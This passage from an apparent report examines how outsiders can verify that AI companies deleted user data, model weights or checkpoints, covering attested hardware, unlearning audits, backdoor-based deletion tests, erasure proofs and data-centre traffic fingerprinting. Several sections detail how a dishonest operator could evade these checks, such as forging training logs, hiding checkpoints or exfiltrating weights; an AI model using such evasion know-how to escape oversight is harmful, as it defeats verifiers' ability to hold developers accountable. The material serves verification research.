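Researchers have repeatedly found ways around these hardware protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) cites a dozen papers on flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that isolate virtual machines. These flaws matter for AI because NVIDIA's protected GPUs depend on a processor that uses one of these technologies, so a breach there also undermines the GPU's protection.

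Chip makers can fix many flaws by updating the software built into the chip, so a verifier should check that the signed report covers the version of that software and that the customer's device rejects outdated versions.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In October 2025, after academic teams showed that people with physical access could defeat current protections, Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to Gu and colleagues. This limit is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a cloud company it mostly trusts, but it is much less reassuring when the company that promised to delete the data also owns the building.

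NVIDIA's system is also hard for outsiders to judge. Gu and colleagues had to infer how it works from patents, intercepted messages and the published parts of its software. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA before publishing.

Apple assumes that a well-resourced attacker may be able to break into a server. It takes detailed images of the components during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre in front of an outside observer. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a public report prepared with the accounting firm Ernst & Young, concerns the company's controls over this provisioning system. These measures make large-scale tampering more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but they can't rule out cooperation between a few insiders with access to the machines.

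*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Attestation therefore can't rule out concealment by the machines' owner, though it makes concealment more expensive and means more people have to take part. It is good evidence that a company isn't keeping data through error or neglect, because an engineer can't accidentally switch on a log that the permitted software doesn't contain.

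### What these methods cost

Encrypting each user's data separately is affordable for a large company, and most of the cost comes from managing the keys. The company has to protect billions of keys from loss while making sure it can destroy any one of them, and those aims conflict. Adding encryption later costs more, because the company must find and rewrite everything it has already stored in plain text.

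Attested hardware is more demanding. Data must be encrypted whenever they pass between the processor and the GPU, which takes time. Model size has also been an obstacle. Gu and colleagues could protect only one GPU at a time on their test machine, with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a two-terabyte model would need at least 25. Newer hardware can protect several GPUs together, and Apple describes its system on Google Cloud as able to work at global scale, so protecting large models is now more a question of price than of feasibility.

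Running such a service also has drawbacks. Engineers can't log in to a faulty server to diagnose it, and every new log needs planning and review. The company has to publish software that it might prefer to keep secret. Features that depend on saved conversations need storage elsewhere, such as on the user's device. These drawbacks seem reasonable for medical or legal conversations, but a small company may struggle to justify them for a recipe assistant.

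### Monitoring for misuse inside the protected environment

A provider that keeps nothing can still check requests for misuse by including an automated filter in the software that the hardware measures. The filter reads each chat in plain text, as the model does, but sends out only what the published code allows. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already restricts what staff receive, and with attestation, customers could check such a limit themselves.

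The size of the filter's output limits how much of a chat it can leak. If the filter can send only one byte per chat, it can report one of 256 results, and leaking a 2,000-character message would take roughly 2,000 reports. If it can attach a free-text explanation, it could copy the whole message there.

To catch attacks spread over many requests, the filter may need to remember earlier requests. The protected environment could encrypt each day's chats with a new key and destroy that key after 30 days. Inspectors could read the deletion rule in the published code. This is a compromise, because the system would hold chats for a month, and anyone who broke the hardware's security during that time could read them.

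It is also difficult for a provider to act on a warning if the system hides who sent each request. Apple's design makes it hard to single out a user, which protects both dissidents and people misusing the model. A provider that wants to ban accounts would need a way to link requests from the same person, such as a random label that changes every month. But that link would make it easier to target the person's data.

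The filter itself may have to stay secret, since publishing it would help attackers avoid it. The company could list only the filter's fingerprint, which would show outsiders whether the filter had changed but not whether it was flagging bomb-making instructions or criticism of the company. The public part of the code could reduce this risk by setting a fixed limit on the share of chats the filter can send to human reviewers, such as one in 10,000. At 100 million chats a day, staff could still see up to 10,000 of them daily, and the company would need an ordinary deletion commitment covering all of those.

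## Testing whether a trained model still carries deleted data

Destroying encryption keys or wiping a server does not change a model that has already trained on the data. Anthropic does not promise to remove data from its existing models. A company that did would have to change those models, and a verifier would need a way to tell whether the change had worked.

### Why the influence of a record remains

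At each step of training, the software takes a batch of records, works out how to adjust each weight so that the model predicts those records slightly better, and makes the adjustment. In simplified form:

final weights = starting weights + sum of all the updates

Deleting a record from storage doesn't change this sum. A company that had saved every update could subtract those that came from the deleted record, a method called amnesiac unlearning. However, *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the record also affected later updates indirectly, because each update depends on the weights at that moment. Subtraction leaves this indirect influence in place.

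Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The only sure way to remove all influence of that data is to retrain the model from scratch without it. For a leading language model, that would mean repeating a very expensive training run, possibly for a single deletion request.

A company can reduce the retraining needed after a deletion by splitting its data into several parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. When a user deletes a record, the company retrains only the model that used it, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that record. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from earlier work showing that this is between 2.45 and 4.63 times faster than full retraining. But the company has to choose this design before it starts training, and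 several smaller models may perform worse than one large one.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it from scratch. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the deleted records so that the model assigns them lower probabilities. This is usually alternated with normal training on other records to limit the damage to the model. Another method trains the model to keep its old answers on retained records and give different ones on deleted records. These methods take much less computation than retraining, but they don't guarantee that the deleted records no longer influence the model.

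When the UK's ICO consulted on generative AI in 2024, developers argued that retraining was impractical and that they could handle erasure requests with output filters, which block certain answers. The ICO responded in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that filters "may not be sufficient" because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". It expects companies to have ways of fulfilling requests that cover the training data and any model that contains personal data.

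A filter can protect people by keeping their details out of ordinary answers. But civil society groups told the ICO that carefully worded prompts can get around filters, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without one. A verifier should therefore ask whether the company changed the weights or only filtered the model's answers.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text well:

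loss = −(1/*T*) × sum of log(probability of each word, given the words before it)

*T* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Some texts have a low loss because they are easy to predict. To correct for this, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, divided each record's loss after fine-tuning by its loss before. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on one letter from 3.0 to 2.4, the letter scores 0.80. A similar letter that goes from 3.0 to 2.9 scores 0.97, so the model is more likely to have trained on the first.

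The tester then compares the scores of the deleted records with those of records the model never trained on. Testers often summarize this comparison with the AUC, the probability that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores separate the groups no better than chance, and researchers often treat this as evidence that the model no longer carries the deleted data.

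This inference is sound only if the comparison records are like the deleted ones in every relevant way except that the model didn't train on them. Gulati and Wunder checked this by retraining models without the deleted records, so they knew the models had not learned from them. On summaries of scientific papers, the AUC was about 0.47 for both models, close to the 0.5 expected when a model has trained on neither group. On excerpts from books, it was 0.122 for one model and 0.257 for the other. An AUC of 0.122 separates the groups as strongly as one of 0.878, only in the opposite direction, so a tester who relied on the book comparison would have wrongly accused a company that had deleted the data.

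The test probably failed because the comparison books came from a different collection. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused excerpts from the same collection as the deleted ones, the AUC for the second model rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the failure and tried it on only one of the two models, so the result is good evidence about that case but doesn't show that every test using these books is wrong.

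The problem is much worse for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Retraining the model to check the comparison group would usually cost too much, and outsiders can't do it at all. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that membership inference gives weak and confounded signals on large language models. This is to be expected, because a single record among trillions of words changes the weights very little, and the model may have read near-copies of it elsewhere. Comparison texts are also often newer than the training data, so a test may detect the date of a text instead of whether the model trained on it.

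These results also have no reliable error rate. To claim that a test wrongly flags only 1% of companies, a tester has to know how the model would have scored the record if it had never trained on it, and nobody knows that for a news article from 2019.

A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the planted record at random. The tester writes 1,000 nonsense sentences of the same form, picks one by lottery and puts it in a chat from a canary account. A later model that never trained on the planted sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than each of the other 999. The tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. A negative result means little, because the model may have trained on the sentence once without memorising it.

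### Planting a backdoor

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, proposed planting a much stronger signal. Their test uses a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give an answer chosen in advance. For a service that trains an image classifier on its users' photos, the test works like this:

1. Before uploading her photos, a user changes four pixels in half of them, using a secret pattern, and labels those photos "frog" whatever they show.
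2. After the company trains its model, she adds the pattern to new photos and measures how often the model answers "frog". This is *p*, the hit rate if the company keeps her data.
3. She repeats the measurement with a different random pattern, which the model has never trained on. This gives *q*, the hit rate to expect if the company removes her data.
4. She asks the company to delete her data, then sends *n* new photos with the secret pattern through an anonymous connection.
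5. If the number of "frog" answers reaches a threshold, she concludes that the model still carries her data.

The number of hits follows a binomial distribution. With hit rate *r*, the chance of exactly *k* hits is C(*n*, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* photos from *n*. Sommer and colleagues illustrate the test with *n* = 5, *q* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.8. If the user sets the threshold at three hits, the chance of falsely accusing an honest company is:

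10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9%

The test misses a dishonest company if there are two or fewer hits, which happens about 5.8% of the time when *r* = 0.8. Changing the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

| Hits needed for an accusation (of 5) | Honest company accused | Dishonest company missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
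| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |

More queries reduce both errors. In the main experiments, 5% of users planted backdoors and each sent 30 queries. Sommer and colleagues set the threshold so that the test would falsely accuse at most one in 1,000 honest companies. They also tested a company that keeps the data but tries to remove the backdoors with a defence called Neural Cleanse.

| Data | Hit rate if data kept | Hit rate if data deleted | Chance of a miss | Chance of a miss with the defence |
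|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 95.6% | 11.0% | 3 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Larger photos (ImageNet) | 93.9% | 0.08% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| News articles (AG News) | 95.6% | 26.5% | 7 × 10⁻¹² | Defence doesn't work on text |

The smallest of these numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because they were calculated from average hit rates as if the queries were independent, and users' results varied. A few users would have accused an honest company because they had high hit rates even though the models had never trained on their data. Someone else had probably chosen a similar pattern and the same label. Users can reduce such errors by pooling their results. The chance that a test would fail to achieve a miss rate as low as 0.1% was up to 8.1% for a user acting alone, but at most 0.04% for three users together.

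The backdoor test suits a service that trains a classifier on its users' labelled photos, and an honest company could use it to find bugs in its own deletion process. It is much harder to use on a chatbot. A user typically needs at least a few dozen records and control over their labels, but chats don't come with labels. The company may also filter out strange text before training, or not train on that user's chats at all. Sommer and colleagues tested classifiers, the largest of which sorted photos into 1,000 categories, but not large language models.

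An outside test also covers only the model that answers the queries. Weng and colleagues warn that a company could remove the data from one copy of a model and keep using another copy that still carries it.

### Why the weights can't settle the question

Even with full access to the weights, a verifier can't in general tell from them whether a model still carries deleted data, as Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. As Eisenhofer and colleagues explain the result, other records in the dataset can approximate one user's contribution to the weights, so a company can claim to have reached the same weights from different datasets.

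A model with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose that Alice's record would move the weight by 0.6 and Bob's would move it by 0.2. A training step on both moves it by the average, 0.4. Carol's record would move it by 0.5 and Dan's by 0.3, so a step on those two would also move it by 0.4. A company that trained on Alice's and Bob's records could therefore produce a log listing Carol's and Dan's, and anyone who reran the step from that log would get the same weight.

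Even an honest rerun of training reproduces a model's billions of weights only approximately, because of small differences between hardware. A verifier therefore has to allow some margin of error, and a careful forger can try to stay within that margin.

A dishonest company could use this to avoid unlearning, by keeping the old model and writing a log that leaves Alice out. An honest company can't prove that it removed her data by showing its weights. Some outside tests are still useful. If a model repeats a long random string that a tester planted, it is very unlikely to have learned the string from other users' records. But for an ordinary record, a verifier needs evidence about how the company trained the model.

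### Proving how the company trained the model

Eisenhofer and colleagues designed a cryptographic proof of this process using a SNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. The company first publishes hashes that commit it to the model, the list of training records and an initially empty list of deleted records. Whenever it trains on new data, it proves that it followed the agreed procedure and that none of the new records is on the deleted list. When a user asks for deletion, the company moves the record to that list, updates the model and proves that it did both correctly. The user also receives a proof that the record is on the deleted list, which they can check without seeing the model or anyone else's data.

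After receiving the proof, the user or an auditor still has to check every later update, because otherwise the company could add the record back unnoticed. A company could also add the same text under a fake user's name, and the system would treat it as a new record. The proof shows that the company followed the agreed unlearning procedure, but not that the procedure works. In the experiments, proving the deletion of ten records took about five minutes with retraining and 53 seconds with a form of gradient ascent. A company might therefore prefer gradient ascent, even though it is less reliable.

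The models were also tiny. The largest was a neural network with four neurons in its hidden layer and around 50 weights. Proving that it had trained correctly on 100 records took 24 minutes on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory, and checking the proof took almost seven minutes. A model with a trillion weights would have about 20 billion times as many, and would train on far more data. Proof systems would have to be vastly more efficient to handle a model that large.

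Trusted hardware is faster because it performs the training itself instead of generating a mathematical proof. Weng and colleagues used Intel SGX, which isolates a small area of a computer's memory. A program running there tracks which records influenced which parts of the model. After a deletion, it retrains the affected parts and signs a statement identifying the new model and the remaining data. It can also sign each prediction, so users know it came from the new model and not an old copy.

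Weng and colleagues tested a two-layer network on about 56,000 shopping records. The tracking added about 3 megabytes of storage, and the model reached 95% accuracy. But the widely used version of SGX gave programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a language model. Newer hardware can also protect GPUs, though it has the weaknesses already described. Weng and colleagues also assume that the protected program has no bugs, and they exclude attacks that steal its secret keys.

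A third approach gives up mathematical certainty to work on larger models. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that the developer hand over a transcript containing the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then runs three kinds of checks.

The first makes it much harder to forge the kind of log Thudi and colleagues described. The developer has to hash the whole dataset and use the result to set the starting weights and the order of the records. Changing one character in the dataset would completely change the order, so a forger would have to find a false dataset whose own order leads to the same final weights. Choi and colleagues argue that this is infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

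Next, the verifier checks whether each checkpoint fits the data the developer says the model had just trained on. Language models predict text unusually well immediately after training on it, and the effect then fades. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on those records, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped some of the data. Testing 1% of the records is usually enough to detect the effect. Third, the verifier reruns any suspicious stretch of training and compares the results with the developer's.

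Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and tested some of the checks on models with up to 1 billion. The first two checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and rerunning stretches of training requires more computation on top of that.

Their method is weakest at detecting when a developer secretly trains on data it claims to have left out, which is what matters most for verifying deletion. The verifier can't test for records it doesn't know about. Large additions are detectable because they move the weights further than expected between two checkpoints. In one experiment, adding 5% more data from a different source to a stretch of training with about 490 million tokens produced a visible jump. The addition was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 200 books. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions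 would go undetected. The method might therefore catch a developer that trained on an entire pirate library it had promised to delete, especially if it used the books all at once, but it wouldn't catch one that trained on a single user's chats.

Deleting data also conflicts somewhat with keeping a complete transcript. If a company deletes a record that an old model trained on, nobody can rerun that part of the old model's training. The company can keep the record's hash, which would identify the record if a copy turned up but can't replace it in a rerun. A transcript is therefore more useful for showing what data was left out of a new model's training than for checking how an old model was trained.

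| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues: cryptographic proof | About 50 weights | 24 minutes to prove training on 100 records | Someone checks every later update; no fake users |
| Weng and colleagues: trusted hardware | Two layers, about 56,000 records | About 3 MB of extra storage, plus retraining | The hardware is secure and the program has no bugs |
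| Choi and colleagues: training transcript | 1 billion weights | From 1.3% of the original computation | The verifier may see the data, weights and code; any undeclared data are substantial |

Other proposals verify something narrower. In *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a developer trains one image model with several built-in settings, each of which makes it forget certain categories. An authority that holds secret matrices can then check which setting a released model uses. This could catch a company that released the wrong version, but it doesn't show that the data for the forgotten categories no longer influence the weights that all the settings share.

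### What audits in 2026 found

Three studies from 2026 tested how far verifiers can trust the usual evidence of unlearning. Gulati and Wunder went beyond checking the comparison group and tested three approximate methods on a small language model with about 1 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 summaries of scientific papers and tried to remove 200 of them. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions at once:

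- Its AUC for membership had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its loss on the deleted records had to rise at least half as much as it did after retraining, while its loss on the retained records could change by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by no more than 10% on retained or new records.

Retraining met all three conditions in each of three runs. None of the tested settings for the approximate methods did. In one series of tests with gradient ascent, four of the seven settings had an average AUC in the right range but increased perplexity on the retained records at least twelvefold. A badly damaged model predicts everything poorly, so its scores for deleted and other records look alike, and anyone who checked only the AUC would have mistaken the damage for successful forgetting.

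Gulati and Wunder also tested the effect of ordinary maintenance by training the model on some fresh records without deleting anything. Its loss on the 200 records changed 13% as much as it did after retraining, so a small change in loss between two versions of a model is not evidence of deletion.

An auditor who has the model from both before and after a deletion can detect much more than an outsider. After retraining, the change in each record's loss distinguished deleted from retained records with an AUC above 0.99. But even with both models, an auditor would get many false alarms when deletions are rare. With 100 retained records for each deleted one, Gulati and Wunder estimate that only 37% to 79% of the records that the two best methods flag would actually have been deleted.

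These results come from small models, a few settings and three runs per test, so they don't show that approximate unlearning always fails. Still, they mean a company using it should first have to show that the audit gives the right answer on a retrained model.

Tiwary and colleagues looked for evidence a company could give to the person who asked for deletion. They tested eleven unlearning methods on language models with up to 8 billion weights, using news, books, and questions about fictitious authors. Each method had to remove the requested material, preserve the rest, avoid revealing to outsiders what it had removed, and leave a measurable difference that the company could show an auditor. None did all four in the main comparison. Ten damaged the model's performance on the retained material, and the other revealed too much to outsiders about what it had removed.

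The proposed solution trains the model to produce evidence of deletion. For each deleted passage, it lowers the log-probabilities the model assigns to the words, aiming for an average drop of at least 6 from the original model, which typically makes each word about 400 times less likely. The size of the drop almost perfectly separates deleted from retained records.

A large gap is weaker evidence of deletion than it looks. The company chooses the measurement and then trains the model to score well on it, so a large gap mostly shows that this training worked, not that the data can't be recovered in another way. The user-facing system also drafts its answers with the original model, which was trained on the deleted data, and rejects drafts that show too large a gap. By the ICO's reasoning, this looks much more like an output filter than deletion. The company also has to keep the original model,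 so a verifier who accepted the gap as proof of deletion would overlook a complete copy of what the company promised to remove.

A third study, Shen and Li's *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), found that published results may not describe the particular file a company is using. Many image models store the average and variance of each layer's signals alongside their weights. Shen and Li took 263 checkpoints that other researchers had released and whose published scores they could reproduce, then recalculated these statistics from retained data without changing any weights.

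The researchers examined 221 of the checkpoints in detail. In 47 of them, accuracy on the deleted data moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. In one case, the accuracy gap between deleted and new images rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points, crossing the benchmark's limit of 5. Twelve verdicts changed, but only two of those changes passed all of the researchers' stricter checks. Including deleted records in the recalculation made almost no difference, which suggests that the stored statistics were out of date rather than hiding deleted data.

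Language models generally don't store these statistics, so the numbers don't apply to them. But the shifts varied between checkpoints made with the same method, so a good average result in a paper is weak evidence about an individual model. A verifier should test the exact checkpoint the company runs and record how the company prepared it.

### What a verifier can conclude today

Verification is most likely to succeed for fine-tuning. Suppose a law firm has an AI company fine-tune a model on 1,000 documents, then asks it to delete 200 of them. The company knows exactly which documents it used, still has the base model and can usually afford to repeat the fine-tuning without the 200. It should use the retrained model instead of approximate unlearning. The verifier can compare the remaining files with the agreed list of hashes, rerun some or all of the training and check that the service uses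 the new model.

If the company insists on an approximate method, the verifier should ask for several retrained models as controls. The approximate version should pass only if the tests give the right result on the controls and the version in use then meets every condition. If it passes, the verifier could reasonably conclude that the fine-tuning no longer noticeably reflects the deleted documents. That conclusion doesn't cover the base model, which may have trained on the same documents if they were ever online.

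A verifier can sometimes show that a model was pre-trained on certain data, for example because it reproduces a planted string. But none of the methods above can show that a large model no longer carries one person's record. If a company claims to have removed such a record without retraining, the verifier should treat the claim as unproven, even if the model never repeats the record and every membership test gives a result near chance.

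A company can make a more testable promise about pre-training: to leave the data out of every training run that starts after a stated date, and to stop using older models by another date. An auditor can check the first part by searching the new training files before the run begins. Retiring the older models, like deleting whole models under a regulator's order, avoids the need to measure one record's influence, but somebody then has to check that the old weights are gone.

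## Checking that model weights and dangerous files are gone

Model weights take up a lot of space, which helps a verifier. A model with 500 billion two-byte weights fills a terabyte. If a company fills all of a machine's storage with other data and shows that the data are there, the machine has no room left for the weights. Cryptographers call this a proof of secure erasure.

### Filling a device with random bits

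*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the first such protocol, designed for small devices such as wireless sensors. The protocol was meant to ensure that no malware remained on a sensor before its owner installed new software. In the simplest version, the verifier sends the sensor enough random bits to fill its writable memory. The sensor stores them all, overwriting whatever was there, and then sends them back.

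Nobody can compress random bits, so a sensor that keeps some of its old contents doesn't have room for all the new bits and can't return them correctly. This holds however much computing power malware on the sensor has.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the sensor return only a hash of the bits, using the last bits to arrive as a key for the calculation. The sensor can't start until it has the key, so it has to store everything that came before. With an unkeyed hash, a compromised sensor could process each bit as it arrived and then throw it away. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, the transfer took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took 28.

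The proof mainly requires that the verifier knows how much memory the sensor has, that the sensor's hardware is unmodified, and that the sensor communicates with nobody else during the test. If it could contact another computer, that computer could store the random bits for it. These conditions are plausible for a sensor on a workbench, but much harder to guarantee for a server with fast connections to thousands of other servers.

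### Why the test needs a time limit

A rack of AI servers can hold 500 terabytes, and filling it with random data sent over a typical link would take two to three hours. The verifier could instead send a short random seed and have the servers generate the data from it. But a dishonest server could then delete part of the data and regenerate it when the verifier asked for it.

A time limit prevents this if recomputing the filling takes longer than reading it, which depends on how the server generates it. Suppose the filling is a simple chain of numbers, called labels, each the hash of the one before. The server could keep every hundredth label, use the other 99% of the space for a checkpoint, and recompute any missing label with at most 99 hashes, which takes a few millionths of a second.

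Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed a network of labels that doesn't allow this shortcut. Each label is a hash of its own position and the labels that feed into it:

label of *v* = *H*(*v*, label of parent 1, label of parent 2, …)

The server computes many temporary labels and stores only those that are hard to recompute. If it keeps only enough data for 90 of every 100 labels, at least ten will each take a long sequence of hashes to recompute. Each hash needs the result of the one before, so extra processors wouldn't speed this up much.

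The test then has three steps:

1. Fill: The verifier sends a fresh seed, and the server fills its storage with the labels.
2. Challenge: The verifier asks for the label at a random position and starts a timer.
3. Check: The verifier accepts the answer only if it is correct and arrives in time, then repeats the challenge at other positions.

A server that keeps a fraction *k* of the labels passes *r* challenges with probability at most about *k*^*r*. In an example from Bursuc and colleagues, malware that occupies 6 of a device's 100 kilobytes of memory has less than a one in 1,000 chance of surviving 112 challenges undetected.

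Because of the time limit, the verifier also doesn't have to cut the device off from all communication. The verifier only has to make sure that any helper is too far away to receive the question and reply in time. A distant helper can still send data before each challenge.

Some erasure protocols give much weaker guarantees. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small devices and found them feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds. One protocol from 2014 can prove that only 1/32 of the memory was erased, which would leave the erasure of more than 14 of 15 terabytes unproven.

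Gil-Pons and colleagues also warn that these protocols aren't designed to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering old data. A company should therefore still purge or destroy its drives before selling or discarding them.

### Trying it on AI hardware

The engineering firm Amodo Design tested this approach in 2026, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. It first ran the protocol on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped over 1,900 megabytes of the Pi's 2 gigabytes of memory along with an attached drive. It then measured how fast a server processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU could compute the labels.

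A single large network for 130 gibibytes of memory would require computing about 2,084 labels for every one the server kept, which would take about 61 hours. Amodo cut the time sharply by dividing the memory among many smaller networks. Scaling up from its tests, it estimated that generating the labels for the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, one shelf in a rack of NVIDIA's AI servers, would take 43 minutes.

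Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte drive was advertised at a write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed down after about 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes per second. Filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might help.

These are estimates, and Amodo had to correct its first set because it had left out part of the security requirement. The safety margin also looks thin. Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond, in which its processor could compute about 40,900 hashes, so it built networks in which recomputing a missing label takes at least 65,536 hashes. At the processor's measured speed, that many hashes take 1.6 milliseconds, so a company with a secret chip that hashed twice as fast could recompute the label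 within the limit and cheat. A verifier who suspects this can require deeper networks, but the server would then take longer to fill.

A limit of one millisecond also can't rule out that a machine fetched the data from a nearby server. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, puts the time to fetch data from another server's memory at one to two microseconds, hundreds of times shorter than the limit. The verifier therefore has to disconnect the machines from the rest of the data centre or wipe all the connected machines together. Wiping drives one at a time doesn't work either, because the company could move the checkpoint to a drive the verifier has already tested.

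More precise timing might eventually help check that files are gone. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) used timing to distinguish data in a GPU's own memory from data held elsewhere, but treats such measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

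### Finding a hidden checkpoint

Suppose a company has to wipe a server with 15 terabytes of storage but secretly keeps a one-terabyte checkpoint on it. The checkpoint takes the place of one fifteenth of the labels. Each random challenge has a 14 in 15 chance of landing on a label that the server still has, so the chance of catching the company with *n* challenges is:

1 − (14/15)^*n*

Ten challenges give about a 50% chance, and 44 give 95%. Smaller files take more challenges to find.

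| Hidden on a 15-terabyte server | Challenges for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 44 |
| 100 gigabytes | 448 |
| 10 gigabytes | 4,493 |
| 1 gigabyte | About 45,000 |

Even 45,000 challenges take only 45 seconds at one millisecond each, if the verifier has computed the correct answers in advance. The main drawback is that the server is out of use for a day while it fills its disks.

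The test does not cover all storage, because the wiping software needs some memory of its own. Amodo aims to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped. That is about a thousandth of the checkpoint in the example, but enough to hold roughly 100,000 chats of 10 kilobytes each. The method is therefore much better for checking that large models are gone than for checking conversations.

Flash drives have a larger gap, because users can't address all of the drives' storage. At the ratio in the NIST draft's example, drives that offered 15 terabytes would have about two more terabytes that the test couldn't reach, enough for the whole checkpoint. Ordinary software can't use that space, but a company willing to modify the drives' internal software might be able to. A verifier who takes this possibility seriously should have the drives destroyed.

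The company also has to put the data it wants to keep somewhere else during the wipe, and the verifier has to check that place too. If the permitted files stayed on the server and the test filled only the free space, the company could compress those files to make room for data it had promised to delete. Perito and Tsudik describe similar attacks on earlier tests, in which malware made room for itself by compressing legitimate code. A company with 10 terabytes of logs that it could compress by half would gain room for five one-terabyte checkpoints. Compressing the permitted files before the test would remove most of that room.

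The proof's main limitation is that it covers only the machines under test. A company can copy a terabyte to another machine in 20 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, wipe the original server and then pass every challenge without cheating. Verifiers can make such a copy harder to hide by tracking checkpoints, network traffic and hardware.

### Registering every checkpoint

An inspector who arrives at the end of a project may not know how many checkpoints there were. If a training run lasted 200,000 steps and saved its weights every 1,000, it produced 200 checkpoints. The company could destroy three of them in front of the inspector and not mention the rest.

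Cankaya's paper, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests requiring developers to give a cryptographic hash of every checkpoint, but not the weights, to at least one independent body. The draft concerns a possible agreement between rival countries, but a register of these hashes could also support an ordinary deletion commitment. The company would have to show, for each of the 200 files, that it still had the file or that a witness saw it destroyed.

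A register won't include checkpoints that the company never reported. An auditor could look for omissions by comparing the entries with storage logs and the save settings in the training code. For example, if the settings called for a checkpoint between steps 57,000 and 59,000 but the register had none, the company would need to explain why.

A company that deletes the final checkpoint but keeps the previous one and the training data can repeat the last 1,000 steps using about 0.5% of the original computation. This would produce almost the same model, but a small numerical difference would give it a new hash. A promise to destroy a dangerous model should therefore cover the checkpoints leading up to it and any models derived from it, and the register should record which file each model came from.

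### Recording what leaves the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording all traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on each connection would hash the data and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the company would store the data. The verifier could later pick some hashes and have the company submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the hashes and rerun the computations that supposedly produced them.

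The device would also block ways of hiding messages in the traffic by overwriting parts of each packet that a sender can normally choose freely and releasing packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carried no information. Optical splitters would let the company and the verifier each observe what the other's equipment sent, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

If a company sent out a checkpoint labelled as chatbot answers, the facility would fail to reproduce it. But the verifier would first have to choose that part of the record to check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record if 0.1% of the records are false. Under their most wasteful assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. A one-terabyte checkpoint would be less than a millionth of that, so the same 3,200 checks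 would have only about a 0.25% chance of hitting it. For a deletion commitment, software in the secure facility should therefore scan the whole record for anything that doesn't look like a normal answer. This should take much less computation than rerunning the model on everything.

Storing the full record would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

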